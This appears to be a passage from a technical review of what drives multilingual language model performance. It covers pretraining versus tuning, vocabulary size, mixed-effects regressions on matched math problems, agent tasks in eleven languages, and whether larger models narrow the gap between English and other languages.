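Most of the family's improvement over Llama came before post-training. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together raised the 8B model's score from 0.725 to 0.741 for BOUQuET sentences translated into English, but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.616 for those translated from English. The largest gain, from 0.609 to 0.661, was on Bible verses translated from English.

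A separate experiment tested tuning without the extra pretraining. The researchers tuned the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on translations in 25 difficult languages, with 11,000 to 300,000 examples in each, and let it look up similar translations while it worked. In the 20 hardest languages, its wording score for translation from English rose from 9.4 to 20.1. The 8B Omnilingual model scored 24.1 without the lookups or any tuning in those languages. Tuning on that many examples can therefore teach a model a fair amount of a language, but it didn't replace the broader pretraining.

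Some of the advantage comes from the vocabulary. The researchers continued pretraining two 1B models on the same mixture for the same number of steps, one with Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and one with a vocabulary of 256,000. The larger vocabulary raised scores from 17.8 to 22.5 for translation from English and from 35.9 to 38.7 for translation into English. It also nearly halved the number of tokens per sentence across the whole test, so the second model probably trained on more text in the same number of steps.

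TranslateGemma, which had tuning but no extra pretraining, did no better than the ordinary Gemma 3 on this test. At 27B parameters, TranslateGemma averaged 33.9 over both directions and Gemma 3 averaged 34.1. The test measures how closely a translation matches the wording of one human translation, so a good translation can score badly. Still, the result fits the view that tuning did little to widen Gemma's range of languages.

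The encoder-decoder version of Omnilingual MT has 3 billion parameters and scores 36.6, practically the same as the 8B decoder-only model. It is slightly better at translating into English (41.3 against 40.6) and slightly worse at translating from English (31.9 against 32.8). The two versions also differ in training and in the languages they can produce, so the encoder-decoder design may not be why the smaller model scores about as well.

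### The Aya models

Cohere's Aya project began by instruction-tuning a model in 101 languages, more than double the number that instruction tuning had covered before. More than 3,000 people in 110 countries helped build the data and the model, according to *Aya Model* (2024). The 13-billion-parameter model, Aya 101, started from Google's mT5, which had already seen those languages in pretraining. The project could therefore teach the model to follow instructions in Yoruba without teaching it Yoruba from scratch.

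When Alastruey and colleagues ran an extended version of the FLORES translation test, Aya 101 averaged 38.5, ahead of Llama 3 8B (36.0) and Cohere's later Aya Expanse 8B (31.6). Aya Expanse was slightly better at translating from high-resource languages into English, but much worse with the rest. Both Aya models had multilingual tuning, so the difference between them probably comes more from which languages they learned in pretraining.

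Tiny Aya isolates the effect of tuning better because its four chat versions all come from one base model, which has 3.35 billion parameters and supports more than 70 languages. Cohere Labs recommends Earth for West Asian and African languages, Fire for South Asian ones, and Water for those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Global, the version in the INCLUDE-2.0 correlation above, has the best balance. Neither size nor pretraining can explain why different versions suit different regions. The need for several versions also suggests that tuning a model this small toward one region reduces its performance somewhat in the others.

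It is harder to tell how much tuning contributes to Tiny Aya's strengths when comparing it with other models. Tiny Aya Global scored 25.8 on BOUQuET, about the same as Llama 3 8B (25.6), which is more than twice its size. But the two models differ in both pretraining and tuning, and there is no BOUQuET score for Tiny Aya's base model that would separate the two effects. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reports that Tiny Aya does much better in the languages with the most text and trails other models of up to 9 billion parameters in low- and mid-resource languages. The paper's test includes languages such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, which are probably not among the 70 or so that Tiny Aya supports.

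Researchers who build on such a model can easily confuse the effects of the two kinds of training again. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) uses Tiny Aya's base model to study reasoning in the language of the question. Because reasoning takes a lot of text, the researchers first resumed pretraining to extend the model's context limit from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Anyone who compared the finished model with the original Tiny Aya would attribute the effects of that extra pretraining to the reasoning training. A fair comparison would use the extended base model as the baseline.

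## How much does each factor explain when all are estimated together?

Released models usually differ in size, training text and tuning, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of another. They can try to separate these effects with a regression, which fits one formula to the scores of many models. The regression can estimate the effect of size with the other factors held constant, but only if researchers have measured those factors and size doesn't always change with them.

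### Log-odds

Regressions on right and wrong answers usually predict log-odds instead of percentages. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its log-odds $z$ are

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{which means that} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At 50%, success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are 0. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so the log-odds are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

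Log-odds make it easier to compare strong and weak models because, unlike percentages, they have no upper limit. The same effect in log-odds changes the score by fewer percentage points when a model already does well. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a model from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%.

### Matched math problems in 15 languages

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) used such a regression in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* to compare the effects of size, reasoning and language. They turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then made 20 versions of each in each of 15 languages, or 30,000 problems in all. The languages range from English and Chinese to Estonian, Icelandic and Marathi. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and swapped in local currencies and units. Each problem requires the same reasoning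 in every language, so local knowledge can't explain the differences between languages.

The regression covers 35 open-weight models from nine families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All are dense and instruction-tuned. Eleven ran both with and without an extended reasoning mode.

Accuracy rose steeply with size within families. Averaged over the 15 languages, Qwen 2.5 scored 5.4% at 0.5B, 52.7% at 3B, 84.6% at 14B and 91.2% at 72B. But models of similar size also differed widely: without reasoning mode, OLMo 2 7B scored 26.1% and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 86.1%.

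### What random effects do

In simplified form, the regression is

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{size} + \beta_2\,\text{resources} + \beta_3\,\text{reasoning} + \beta_4\,\text{distance} + \dots + u_{\text{family}} + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{language}} + \dots$$

Each $\beta$ is a fixed effect, a single number that applies to every model and language. Each $u$ is a random effect, an adjustment for one family, model or language. For example, if the Qwen 3 models all do better than their sizes suggest, the Qwen 3 family gets a positive adjustment. The regression assumes that each kind of adjustment follows a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the width of that curve. It also includes adjustments for each problem and for each combination of model and language.

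Without a family adjustment, the regression would count the seven Qwen 2.5 models as independent evidence, even though they were trained in mostly the same way. Its estimates would then look more precise than they are.

### The estimated effects

The regression uses the logarithms of model size and resource level, where a language's resource level is the number of Common Crawl pages in that language. Typological distance is how much a language's grammar differs from that of English, based on 103 features such as word order.

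The table shows the effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its values are. For reasoning, it shows the effect of turning the mode on. The baseline is a typical model with 6.9 billion parameters, without reasoning mode, which solves about 50% of typical problems in an average language.

| Change | Effect in log-odds | Accuracy, starting from 50% | Equivalent change in size |
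|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times the parameters | +1.77 | 86% | 3.6 times |
| 7.3 times the web pages in the language | +0.77 | 69% | 1.8 times |
| Reasoning mode on | +0.67 | 66% | 1.6 times |
| Grammar more distant from English by one standard deviation | −0.25 | 44% | 0.8 times |

To convert the first row into a percentage, start with the baseline's log-odds of 0.015. Adding 1.768 for size gives 1.783, and

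$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.783}} \approx 0.86$$

The paper's full results give 1.77 for the size effect. One passage gives 1.88, but that figure matches a version of the regression that leaves out reasoning mode.

The last column makes the effects easier to compare, because a standard deviation is a different size for each factor. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.95 to the log-odds, and doubling a language's web pages adds about 0.27. A language would therefore need about 11 times as many pages to match the effect of doubling the model's size. Enevoldsen and colleagues give a figure of 15 times, apparently from the version without reasoning mode.

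The estimate comes from comparing languages, and languages with more web pages may also have cleaner text or more material on mathematics. Adding 11 times as much text to a model's training therefore might not have the same effect.

### Size and reasoning help most where text is scarce

The regression also includes interactions, which measure whether the effect of one factor depends on another. The interaction between size and resource level is −0.27. A language with 7.3 times as many web pages has an advantage in log-odds of 1.04 for a model with about 2 billion parameters, 0.77 for a model of average size, and 0.51 for a model with 25 billion. Extra parameters therefore help more in languages with less text.

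Part of this interaction could arise because the best models have little left to gain in high-resource languages. A quarter of the scores (each for one model in one language) were above 90%. Among only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction shrank to −0.19 but remained clear.

Reasoning mode also helped more in languages with less text (an interaction of −0.20) and in smaller models. Turning it on raised Qwen 3 1.7B's average score from 57.4% to 75.4%, but Qwen 3 32B's only from 90.9% to 93.1%.

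Neither size nor reasoning had much more effect on languages whose grammar is far from English than on other languages. The interaction between size and grammatical distance was close to zero (0.02). Reasoning had a small positive interaction with distance (0.11), but it did not hold up in alternative versions of the regression.

Typological distance may not be the real obstacle, however, because it is closely correlated with tokenizer fertility (0.8). One way to separate the two is to measure whether a model splits a language into more tokens than other models do. This difference had no clear effect, which fits the earlier evidence that fertility matters less than it seems to.

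The researchers also checked which numbers from the correct solution appeared in each model's response. An increase of one standard deviation in model size raised the log-odds of a number appearing by 0.49 for numbers taken from the problem, 0.93 for intermediate results and 1.88 for the final answer. Larger models may therefore be better mainly at completing a calculation. But, as in the PaLM results, small improvements at each step could produce the same pattern.

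### Does a 32B model in Marathi match a 10B model in English?

Enevoldsen and colleagues summarize the performance loss in a low-resource language by saying that a 32-billion-parameter model in Marathi performs like a 10-billion-parameter model in English. The scores of several tested models suggest a much larger loss. The table compares a large model in Marathi with a smaller one from the same family in English. The OLMo 3 models used reasoning and the others did not.

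| Large model | Marathi (%) | Small model | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.2 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.7 | Gemma 3 4B | 87.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 86.9 | Qwen 3.5 4B | 93.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 69.7 | OLMo 3 7B | 95.5 |

In every row, the smaller model scores higher in English even though the larger one has at least 4.5 times as many parameters, and 24 times as many in Qwen 2.5.

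These examples probably show a larger loss than usual, since Marathi was the weakest language for all four large models. Qwen 3 models did worse in Icelandic than in Marathi. The threefold difference is at best an average, and a poor predictor of how a particular model will do.

### Which model suits which language?

The regression is much better at predicting how hard a language is than at predicting which models will do well in it. Adding the language features to a size-only version accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how well particular models suit particular languages. In a check that let each problem's difficulty vary by language, the figures were 91% and 16%.

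Suppose models average 60% in one language and 80% in another. Resource level and typological distance can explain most of that difference. They explain much less well why one model does 10 points better than expected in Estonian while another of the same size does 10 points worse.

With only 15 languages, a few features could fit the differences between them partly by chance. To test this, the researchers left out each language in turn, refitted the regression to the other 14 and predicted its results. The predictions were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points for a language's overall difficulty and 6.0 for a particular model's score. Testing the models on 10 of the 100 templates in the left-out language cut these errors to 2.4 and 4.2 points, but using only one template made the predictions worse than using none.

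The regression predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. The model averaged 58.5% in the other 14 languages, so it can evidently do much of the arithmetic. The scoring program counted any answer it could not read as wrong, so the model may have lost points in English by not giving its answers in the required form. Apertus-70B also did poorly on the English version of the INCLUDE-2.0 exams, which makes it more plausible that answer format or instruction-following lowered its English scores.

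### How much of the variation between models comes from size?

The regression's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much size explains. One standard deviation of size changes a model's log-odds by 1.77. The family adjustments have a standard deviation of 1.31, and the adjustments for models within a family have one of 0.73. If size is unrelated to these adjustments, its share of the variation in models' overall ability, leaving aside reasoning mode, is

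$$\frac{1.77^2}{1.77^2 + 1.31^2 + 0.73^2} \approx 58\%$$

This share depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. If the sizes had been half as spread out on the logarithmic scale, the effect per standard deviation would have been about 0.88 and the share only 26%, even though doubling a model's parameters would have had the same effect.

Enevoldsen and colleagues favored model families with a wide range of sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to estimate but also raises its effect per standard deviation. Someone choosing between a 7B and a 9B model should care much more about the family than the size, because a family one standard deviation above average has an advantage equivalent to 2.6 times the parameters.

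The same reasoning may help explain why size accounted for less of the variation in INCLUDE-2.0 scores, where the smallest of the 16 models had more than 3 billion parameters. With that spread of sizes, the formula above implies that size accounts for 41% of the variation, which is between the 27% found with Apertus-70B included and the 52% found without it. This is only a rough check, because the tests are very different.

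The estimated effect of size also depends on which models are included. It fell from 1.77 to 1.32 when the regression included only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English. The regression also assumes that size has the same average effect in every family. Romanou and colleagues let the effect vary by family in their regression on exam scores and found large differences.

### What the family adjustment hides

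The adjustment for each model family combines the effects of its training text, tokenizer and tuning. The regression can therefore show that Qwen 3 does better than its size would suggest, but not whether better text or better tuning is responsible. Some of the effect of training text may also appear as an effect of size, because larger models in a family are often trained on more text, as in Gemma 3.

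Resource level doesn't solve this problem, since it is based on the number of pages on the web instead of the number in a model's training text. Every model gets the same value for Danish, even if one was trained on ten times as much Danish text as another.

Results from the families with published training data suggest that the mix of languages in the training text matters. The OLMo models learned from text that was about 90% English. On average, OLMo 2 scored 41.7 points higher in English than in other languages, and OLMo 3 scored 25.0 points higher. For EuroLLM, whose text was about half English, the difference was 7.0 points. But these families also differ in age and tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training text.

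*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It analyzed seven open-weight models on 15 tests in 63 languages, and differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variation in scores on tests of knowledge and understanding. The analysis did not include size as a factor, so that figure combines the effects of size, data, architecture and tuning. With only seven models from four developers, adding size would have done little to separate these effects.

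On reasoning tests, differences in models' overall ability accounted for 12.7% of the variation, while 46.3% came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests. A model that is good at math in many languages may therefore be mediocre at common-sense questions, so the size effect from grade-school math may not apply to multilingual reasoning in general.

### Do decision trees show that size is unimportant?

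In an earlier study, *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) tested models on sorting sentences by topic in 204 languages. The models included BLOOM and its instruction-tuned version BLOOMZ in five sizes each, and XGLM in four. They concluded that model size and architecture do not significantly change which factors matter most, which might seem to show that size hardly matters.

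The conclusion comes from decision trees, which split the languages into two groups using whichever feature best separates high scores from low ones, then split each group again. For the smallest BLOOM model, when only languages in its training text were included, the first split was by resource level. The 15 languages with more resources averaged 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 29 averaged 0.174.

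The researchers built 93 such trees, each for one model, one way of prompting or training it, and one set of languages. When the set included all languages, 29 of 31 trees split first on each language's share of the training text. Most of these splits essentially separated languages seen in training from unseen ones. For unseen languages, the first split was by script in 23 trees and by language family in the other eight.

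These trees can't show whether size raises scores, because each tree uses scores from only one model. If a larger model scored 20 points higher in every language, its tree would split the languages in the same places. The study shows that similar factors make a language hard for small and large models. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal acknowledge that size may affect overall performance.

Other studies have the same limit. *Exploring the Maze of Multilingual Modeling* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2023) used the same method on three models but did not include parameter count. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) applied a related method to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor for all three, but because each model was analyzed separately, that doesn't show whether Wikipedia size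 matters more than parameter count.

Later in 2024, the same researchers and a colleague included model size among the 12 factors they compared in *Beyond Data Quantity* (Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel, 2024). They analyzed three model families (BLOOM, BLOOMZ and XGLM) separately, on two tasks and with two ways of prompting, which made 12 analyses. Each analysis combined the different sizes of one family. Size was the most important factor in six of them. In the other six, the most important factor was either the language's share of the training text or the number of tokens it has in common with other languages.

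The follow-up study doesn't explain the differences between model families, because each analysis covers only one family. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues argue that because their prediction errors are small, they left out no important factor. But a factor shared by all the models in a family, such as the tokenizer or the training recipe, could matter a great deal without affecting those errors.

They also conclude that tuning matters little, because the amount of tuning data in each language hardly helped predict BLOOMZ's scores. But every BLOOMZ model was instruction-tuned, so this doesn't show how the models would have done without it.

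### Facts written in another script

Large models can still have trouble recalling a fact when the question is in a different script from the text in which they learned it. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five reasoning models with 30 to 235 billion total parameters on two sets of questions about local facts, one in 12 languages and the other in 31. Each question has a source language, in which the model probably learned the fact, and was also asked in other languages.

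The regression estimates the difference in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points, associated with each factor. It controls for the model, the source language and the model's score on the Belebele reading test in the question's language. Accuracy was 12.1 points higher on one set and 13.3 on the other when the question and source languages had the same script. After accounting for script, being in the same language family, or even being the same language, made no significant difference.

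This regression can't measure the effect of size either. Qwen3-235B has almost eight times as many total parameters as Qwen3-30B and did best overall on both sets, but its estimated advantage over the smaller model is only 3.8 points on one set and 3.1 on the other. Most of its advantage is already included in its higher Belebele scores. If extra parameters help a model understand a language, holding understanding constant removes much of the benefit of size.

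Some of the script effect could also come from the questions, since rare names are hard to translate into another script. So the researchers gave three of the models the key name in its original language at the start of their reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. This suggests that some errors occur because the model fails to connect the translated name to a fact it has stored.

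Tuning Qwen3-30B on 387 examples of reasoning about how names change between scripts also raised its score on the first set slightly, from 18.1% to 18.9%. At least a small part of the problem therefore does not require a larger model.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

To separate the effects of size, architecture, training data and tuning, researchers would need to train models that combine them in every possible way. The smallest such experiment would have two sizes, two architectures or tokenizers, two data mixtures and two tuning recipes, for 16 combinations. It would need only eight pretraining runs, because researchers could tune one copy of each pretrained model with each recipe. Models of both sizes would have to train on the same amount of text in each language.

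In this design, half the models with each data mixture would be large and half small, so the experiment could separate the effect of size from the effect of data. It would also show how the effect of each factor depends on the other. If extra parameters helped only when a language had enough text, size would have a different effect with each mixture, and no single number could describe how much it explains.

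Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Chang and colleagues varied model size, the amount of text and the similarity of the added languages in models of up to 45 million parameters, but did not vary the tokenizer or tuning. Longpre and colleagues varied model size, the amount of text and the number of languages in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did not vary tuning. Meister and colleagues compared 54 tokenizers at a single model size.

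Dhaliwal and colleagues estimated the effects of size and tuning in one regression, but they started from released models, so they could not control pretraining. None of these experiments varies all four factors. Combining their results is risky, because an effect measured in a model with 45 million parameters may be quite different in one with 8 billion.

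## Does a larger model close the gap between English and other languages?

Larger models usually do better in both English and other languages, so whether the gap closes depends on how you measure it. For example, a small model might solve 40% of a set of tasks in English and 20% of the same tasks in other languages, while a large model solves 90% and 70%.

| Measure of the gap | Small model | Large model | Result |
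|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20 | 20 | No change |
| Other languages' score divided by the English score | 0.50 | 0.78 | Gap narrows |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.98 | 1.35 | Gap widens |

The log-odds figures come from

$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.98, \qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 1.35$$

The gap in percentage points is the number of extra failures per 100 tasks for people who don't use English. The ratio is the share of the model's English performance they get. The log-odds gap also accounts for how rare errors are. The small model fails a third more often in other languages than in English (80% against 60%), but the large one fails three times as often (30% against 10%), which matters to anyone who needs it to be reliable.

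The gap in points also tends to be small for very weak and very strong models, because a model that solves nothing or everything in every language has no gap. The gap can therefore widen at first and narrow later as models improve.

*BenchMAX* (2025) tests several abilities in multiple languages and measures the gap between English and the other languages in points. With few exceptions, larger models scored higher, but they did not always have a smaller gap.

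### Agent tasks in eleven languages

Caciolai and colleagues conclude from their agent tasks that the gap does not close as models get larger. Their test has four kinds of task, with 160 of each kind in every language: searching for information, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. Gemma 4 31B translated the requests and the contents of the simulated apps, using a shared list of terms to keep the names of people and events consistent.

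The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three tries. The ratios and log-odds gaps are calculated from the published averages.

| Agent | English | Other ten languages | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
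| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Claude Opus 4.7 keeps the largest share of its English score, yet it has the second-largest gap in log-odds because it fails so rarely in English. Its gap is 14.0 points with a single try, 9.1 when one success in three tries is enough, and 17.5 when all three must succeed. Claude can evidently do many of these tasks in other languages, but less consistently than in English.

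Some of the gap comes from translation errors. In one task, the agent had to find events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as "job titles". Claude solved the task in all three tries in English but never in those other languages. The researchers estimate that such errors made 6.4% of all task-language combinations impossible. They attribute 35% of the gap to translation, but they based that figure on Claude's failures alone, so the share may differ for other agents.

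Even a correct translation can make a task harder. Linguists who read some of the transcripts found that agents sometimes did too much in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, because the requests lacked the articles and plural endings that English uses to show how many items a person means. A larger model can't recover information that the translated request doesn't contain.

### Four Qwen 3.5 models

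Caciolai and colleagues based their conclusion about model size on four Qwen 3.5 models. The scores below are from single attempts, with the models set to reason only briefly.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | English | Other ten languages | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 27B | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 35B | 3B | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
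| 122B | 10B | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 397B | 17B | 31.6 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Among the three mixture-of-experts models, the gap between English and the average of the other languages grows from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest. But the other languages' average rises by 94% and the English score by 78%, so the ratio of the two increases from 0.55 to 0.60. The log-odds gap hardly changes. These results support the claim that the gap didn't close, but it widened only when measured in points.

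Individual languages also changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Between the same two models, Hindi rose from 17% to 29% as a share of the English score, while Indonesian fell from 83% to 68%. Indonesian was the smaller model's best language after English, so it had the smallest gap to close.

The evidence is also fairly noisy. Each English score comes from 640 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Faulty translations may add a little to the widening too, because a strong model loses more points to impossible tasks than a weak model, which would have failed more of them anyway. If the faulty 6.4% were otherwise typical tasks, they would lower the 397B model's score by about 2 points and the 35B model's by about 1.

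The gap also does not rise steadily with total or active parameters. In order of total parameters, the gaps are 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points. In order of active parameters, they are 8.1, 7.5, 12.7 and 10.4. The paper describes steady growth because it lists the models by average score. The gap in points tracks average score more closely than size, as you would expect on a test where the best of these models solves less than a third of the tasks.

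The researchers also say that overall scores track active parameters, but the dense 27B model has the most active parameters and scores slightly below the 397B model over all eleven languages (18.1% against 20.0%). Total parameters predict the order even less well, since the 27B model has the fewest and comes second. Four models are too few to show whether active or total parameters matter more.

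### Exam questions with the same answer everywhere

The regression on INCLUDE-2.0 by Romanou and colleagues tests directly whether size narrows the gap, because it includes each region-independent question in both the original language and English. Without its adjustments for model family, language and question, the regression is

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N + \beta_2\, c + \beta_3\, c \ln N$$

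where $z$ is the log-odds of a correct answer and $N$ the parameter count. The variable $c$ is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. At average size, the gap is $\beta_2$, which they estimate at −0.37. The interaction $\beta_3$ is the amount by which the gap narrows each time $\ln N$ rises by 1, or when a model becomes about 2.7 times as large.

The estimate of $\beta_3$ is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.45. The point estimate implies that ten times the parameters would roughly halve the average gap. But the interval also includes values at which the gap would more than double, and others at which it would reverse, with models doing better in the original language. The researchers therefore found no reliable evidence that the gap narrows.

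But the gap on these questions shrinks in four of the five families with more than one size in the main results. The last column shows each family's change on the same scale as $\beta_3$.

| Family | Parameters | English gap in points | Narrowing in log-odds per unit of $\ln N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 9.2, 6.2, 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 16.3, 10.1 | 0.11 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B, 32B | 16.5, 13.0 | 0.10 |
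| Qwen 3 | 8B, 14B, 32B | 9.6, 8.7, 7.3 | 0.06 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 9.2, 9.2 | 0.00 |

The average of the last column is 0.07, almost the same as the regression's estimate of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain, so "no reliable evidence" of narrowing is not evidence that size doesn't help.

The smallest models in the regression are probably mostly guessing, so they would score near 25% in both languages and show almost no gap. If the gap widens as models start to learn and narrows as they get better, a straight line through all sizes would understate the narrowing among larger models. The regression also weights every question equally, while the table weights every language equally, so languages with thousands of questions have far more influence on the regression.

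Enevoldsen and colleagues found clearer evidence on grade-school math, where increasing model size narrowed the log-odds gap between languages with more text and those with less, but did not narrow the gap due to grammatical distance from English.

The gap on these exams can also narrow without a large increase in model size. On the same region-independent questions, the gap is 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B and 4.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

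### Reasoning in English or in the language of the question

A model can read a question in Thai and reason about it in English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding a language separately from reasoning in it. In one condition, models read a problem in one of nine languages and reasoned in English, which mainly tests whether they understood the question. In the other, they also had to reason in the language of the question.

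To study the effect of size, the researchers used four reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all four from Qwen 2.5 models by training them on the same 800,000 worked solutions. The researchers tested them on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students.

When the models reasoned in English, size helped close the gap in some languages:

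- In Chinese and French, even the 1.5B model did about as well as on the English problems.
- In Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian, models from 7B up came close to their English scores, and the larger ones stayed within roughly 10% of them.
- In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, even the 32B model remained far below its English score.

When the models reasoned in the language of the question instead of English, the 32B model's accuracy fell by 28.8% on average. In all nine languages, it did no better than the 7B model did in English. Scores in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every size.

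In the PaLM experiments, by contrast, reasoning in English helped only slightly. Barua and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the reasoning. The grade-school problems in those experiments took a few steps, but models can write tens of thousands of tokens on a competition problem, which gives them many more chances to make mistakes in a language they write less well.

The researchers then compared models of similar size with different pretraining. They tuned each on the same 20,000 English solutions and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last two columns are averages over the nine languages.

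| Pretrained model | English problems (%) | Other languages, reasoning in English (%) | Other languages, reasoning in that language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 |

Qwen 3 8B is barely larger than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its score when reasoning in the other languages is almost twice as high. It was trained on twice as much text, in 119 languages and dialects instead of 29. The comparison can't separate the effect of more text from that of more languages, but the small difference in size can explain very little of the improvement.

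Gemma 3 12B has the smallest gap when it reasons in English, at 2.2 points, compared with 4.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But Gemma also has the lowest English score, and Qwen solves far more problems in the other languages. So a small gap is a poor reason to choose a model unless its scores are also high.

Extra pretraining on one subject can widen the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen 2.5 7B trained on more than a trillion additional tokens, mostly mathematics in English and Chinese. After the same tuning, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on English problems, but 46 points lower when reasoning in French and 36 points lower when reasoning in Chinese, even though the extra training included Chinese.

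DeepSeek built its 1.5B and 7B models from the math versions of Qwen 2.5 and the two larger ones from the ordinary versions, which also complicates the comparison by size. If anything, this difference should have made the larger models look better at reasoning in other languages, so it can't explain why they improved so little.

Tuning a model on more reasoning text in a language can narrow the gap without extra parameters. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes tuning Qwen 3 8B on translated reasoning text in six languages. Swahili trailed French, German, Spanish and Chinese by about 18% with the smallest amount of text and by 7% with the largest.

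### Do facts learned in one language reach the others?

Much of the information a model learns comes from English text, so part of the gap depends on whether it can use that information in other languages. This is hard to test because the same fact may appear in the training text in several languages. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using facts about films, music and sports that were too recent to be in the models' original training text. They discarded any item a model could already describe, trained the model further on documents in one language, and then tested it with multiple-choice questions in that language and four others.

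The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the training language that the model also answered correctly in another language. Larger models had higher scores in every model family, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Size clearly helped on questions about films and sports but made little difference on music, where scores were already high.

Model families also differed widely. Among models of similar size, average transfer scores ranged from 0.57 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer to and from Japanese and Chinese was weaker than among English, French and Spanish. It also depended on direction. Facts often transferred less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

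The scores probably overstate how well knowledge transfers. Each question has four options, so a model that had learned nothing would get a quarter of them right in the second language by guessing. The test also covers only five widely written languages, so it gives little evidence of whether larger models are better at transferring facts to languages like Swahili or Telugu.

### Finding the right idea but not the word

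A model may work out an answer but be unable to express it in the language of the question. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* by having models translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity at each layer into the words it would produce if processing stopped there.

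In their middle layers, models often represented the right meaning in the wrong language. When translating the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, for example, a model might reach the English word "cat" but fail to produce the Marathi one. The researchers count this as a translation failure rather than a failure to find the meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, translation failures made up 59% of all errors on average, and 91% of errors when translating from Spanish to Marathi.

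In a repeat of the test on four language pairs, the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B found the right meaning about as often as those of the 8B model, but the 70B model gave the right final answer more often. On this task, the extra parameters helped mainly with producing the target language, though translation failures still made up a large share of the errors.

The method may exaggerate that share because it gives a model many chances to succeed. It counts the meaning as found if the right word appears at any layer before the last, in any language except the source. Four language pairs are also a small sample, and translating a word requires far less than writing an explanation. But the results suggest one reason a large model can understand a language much better than it writes it.

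### The gap in leading closed models

On the INCLUDE-2.0 exams, the leading closed models appear to do better in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English, GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% and 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74.5% and 70.2%. Most open-weight models did better in English.

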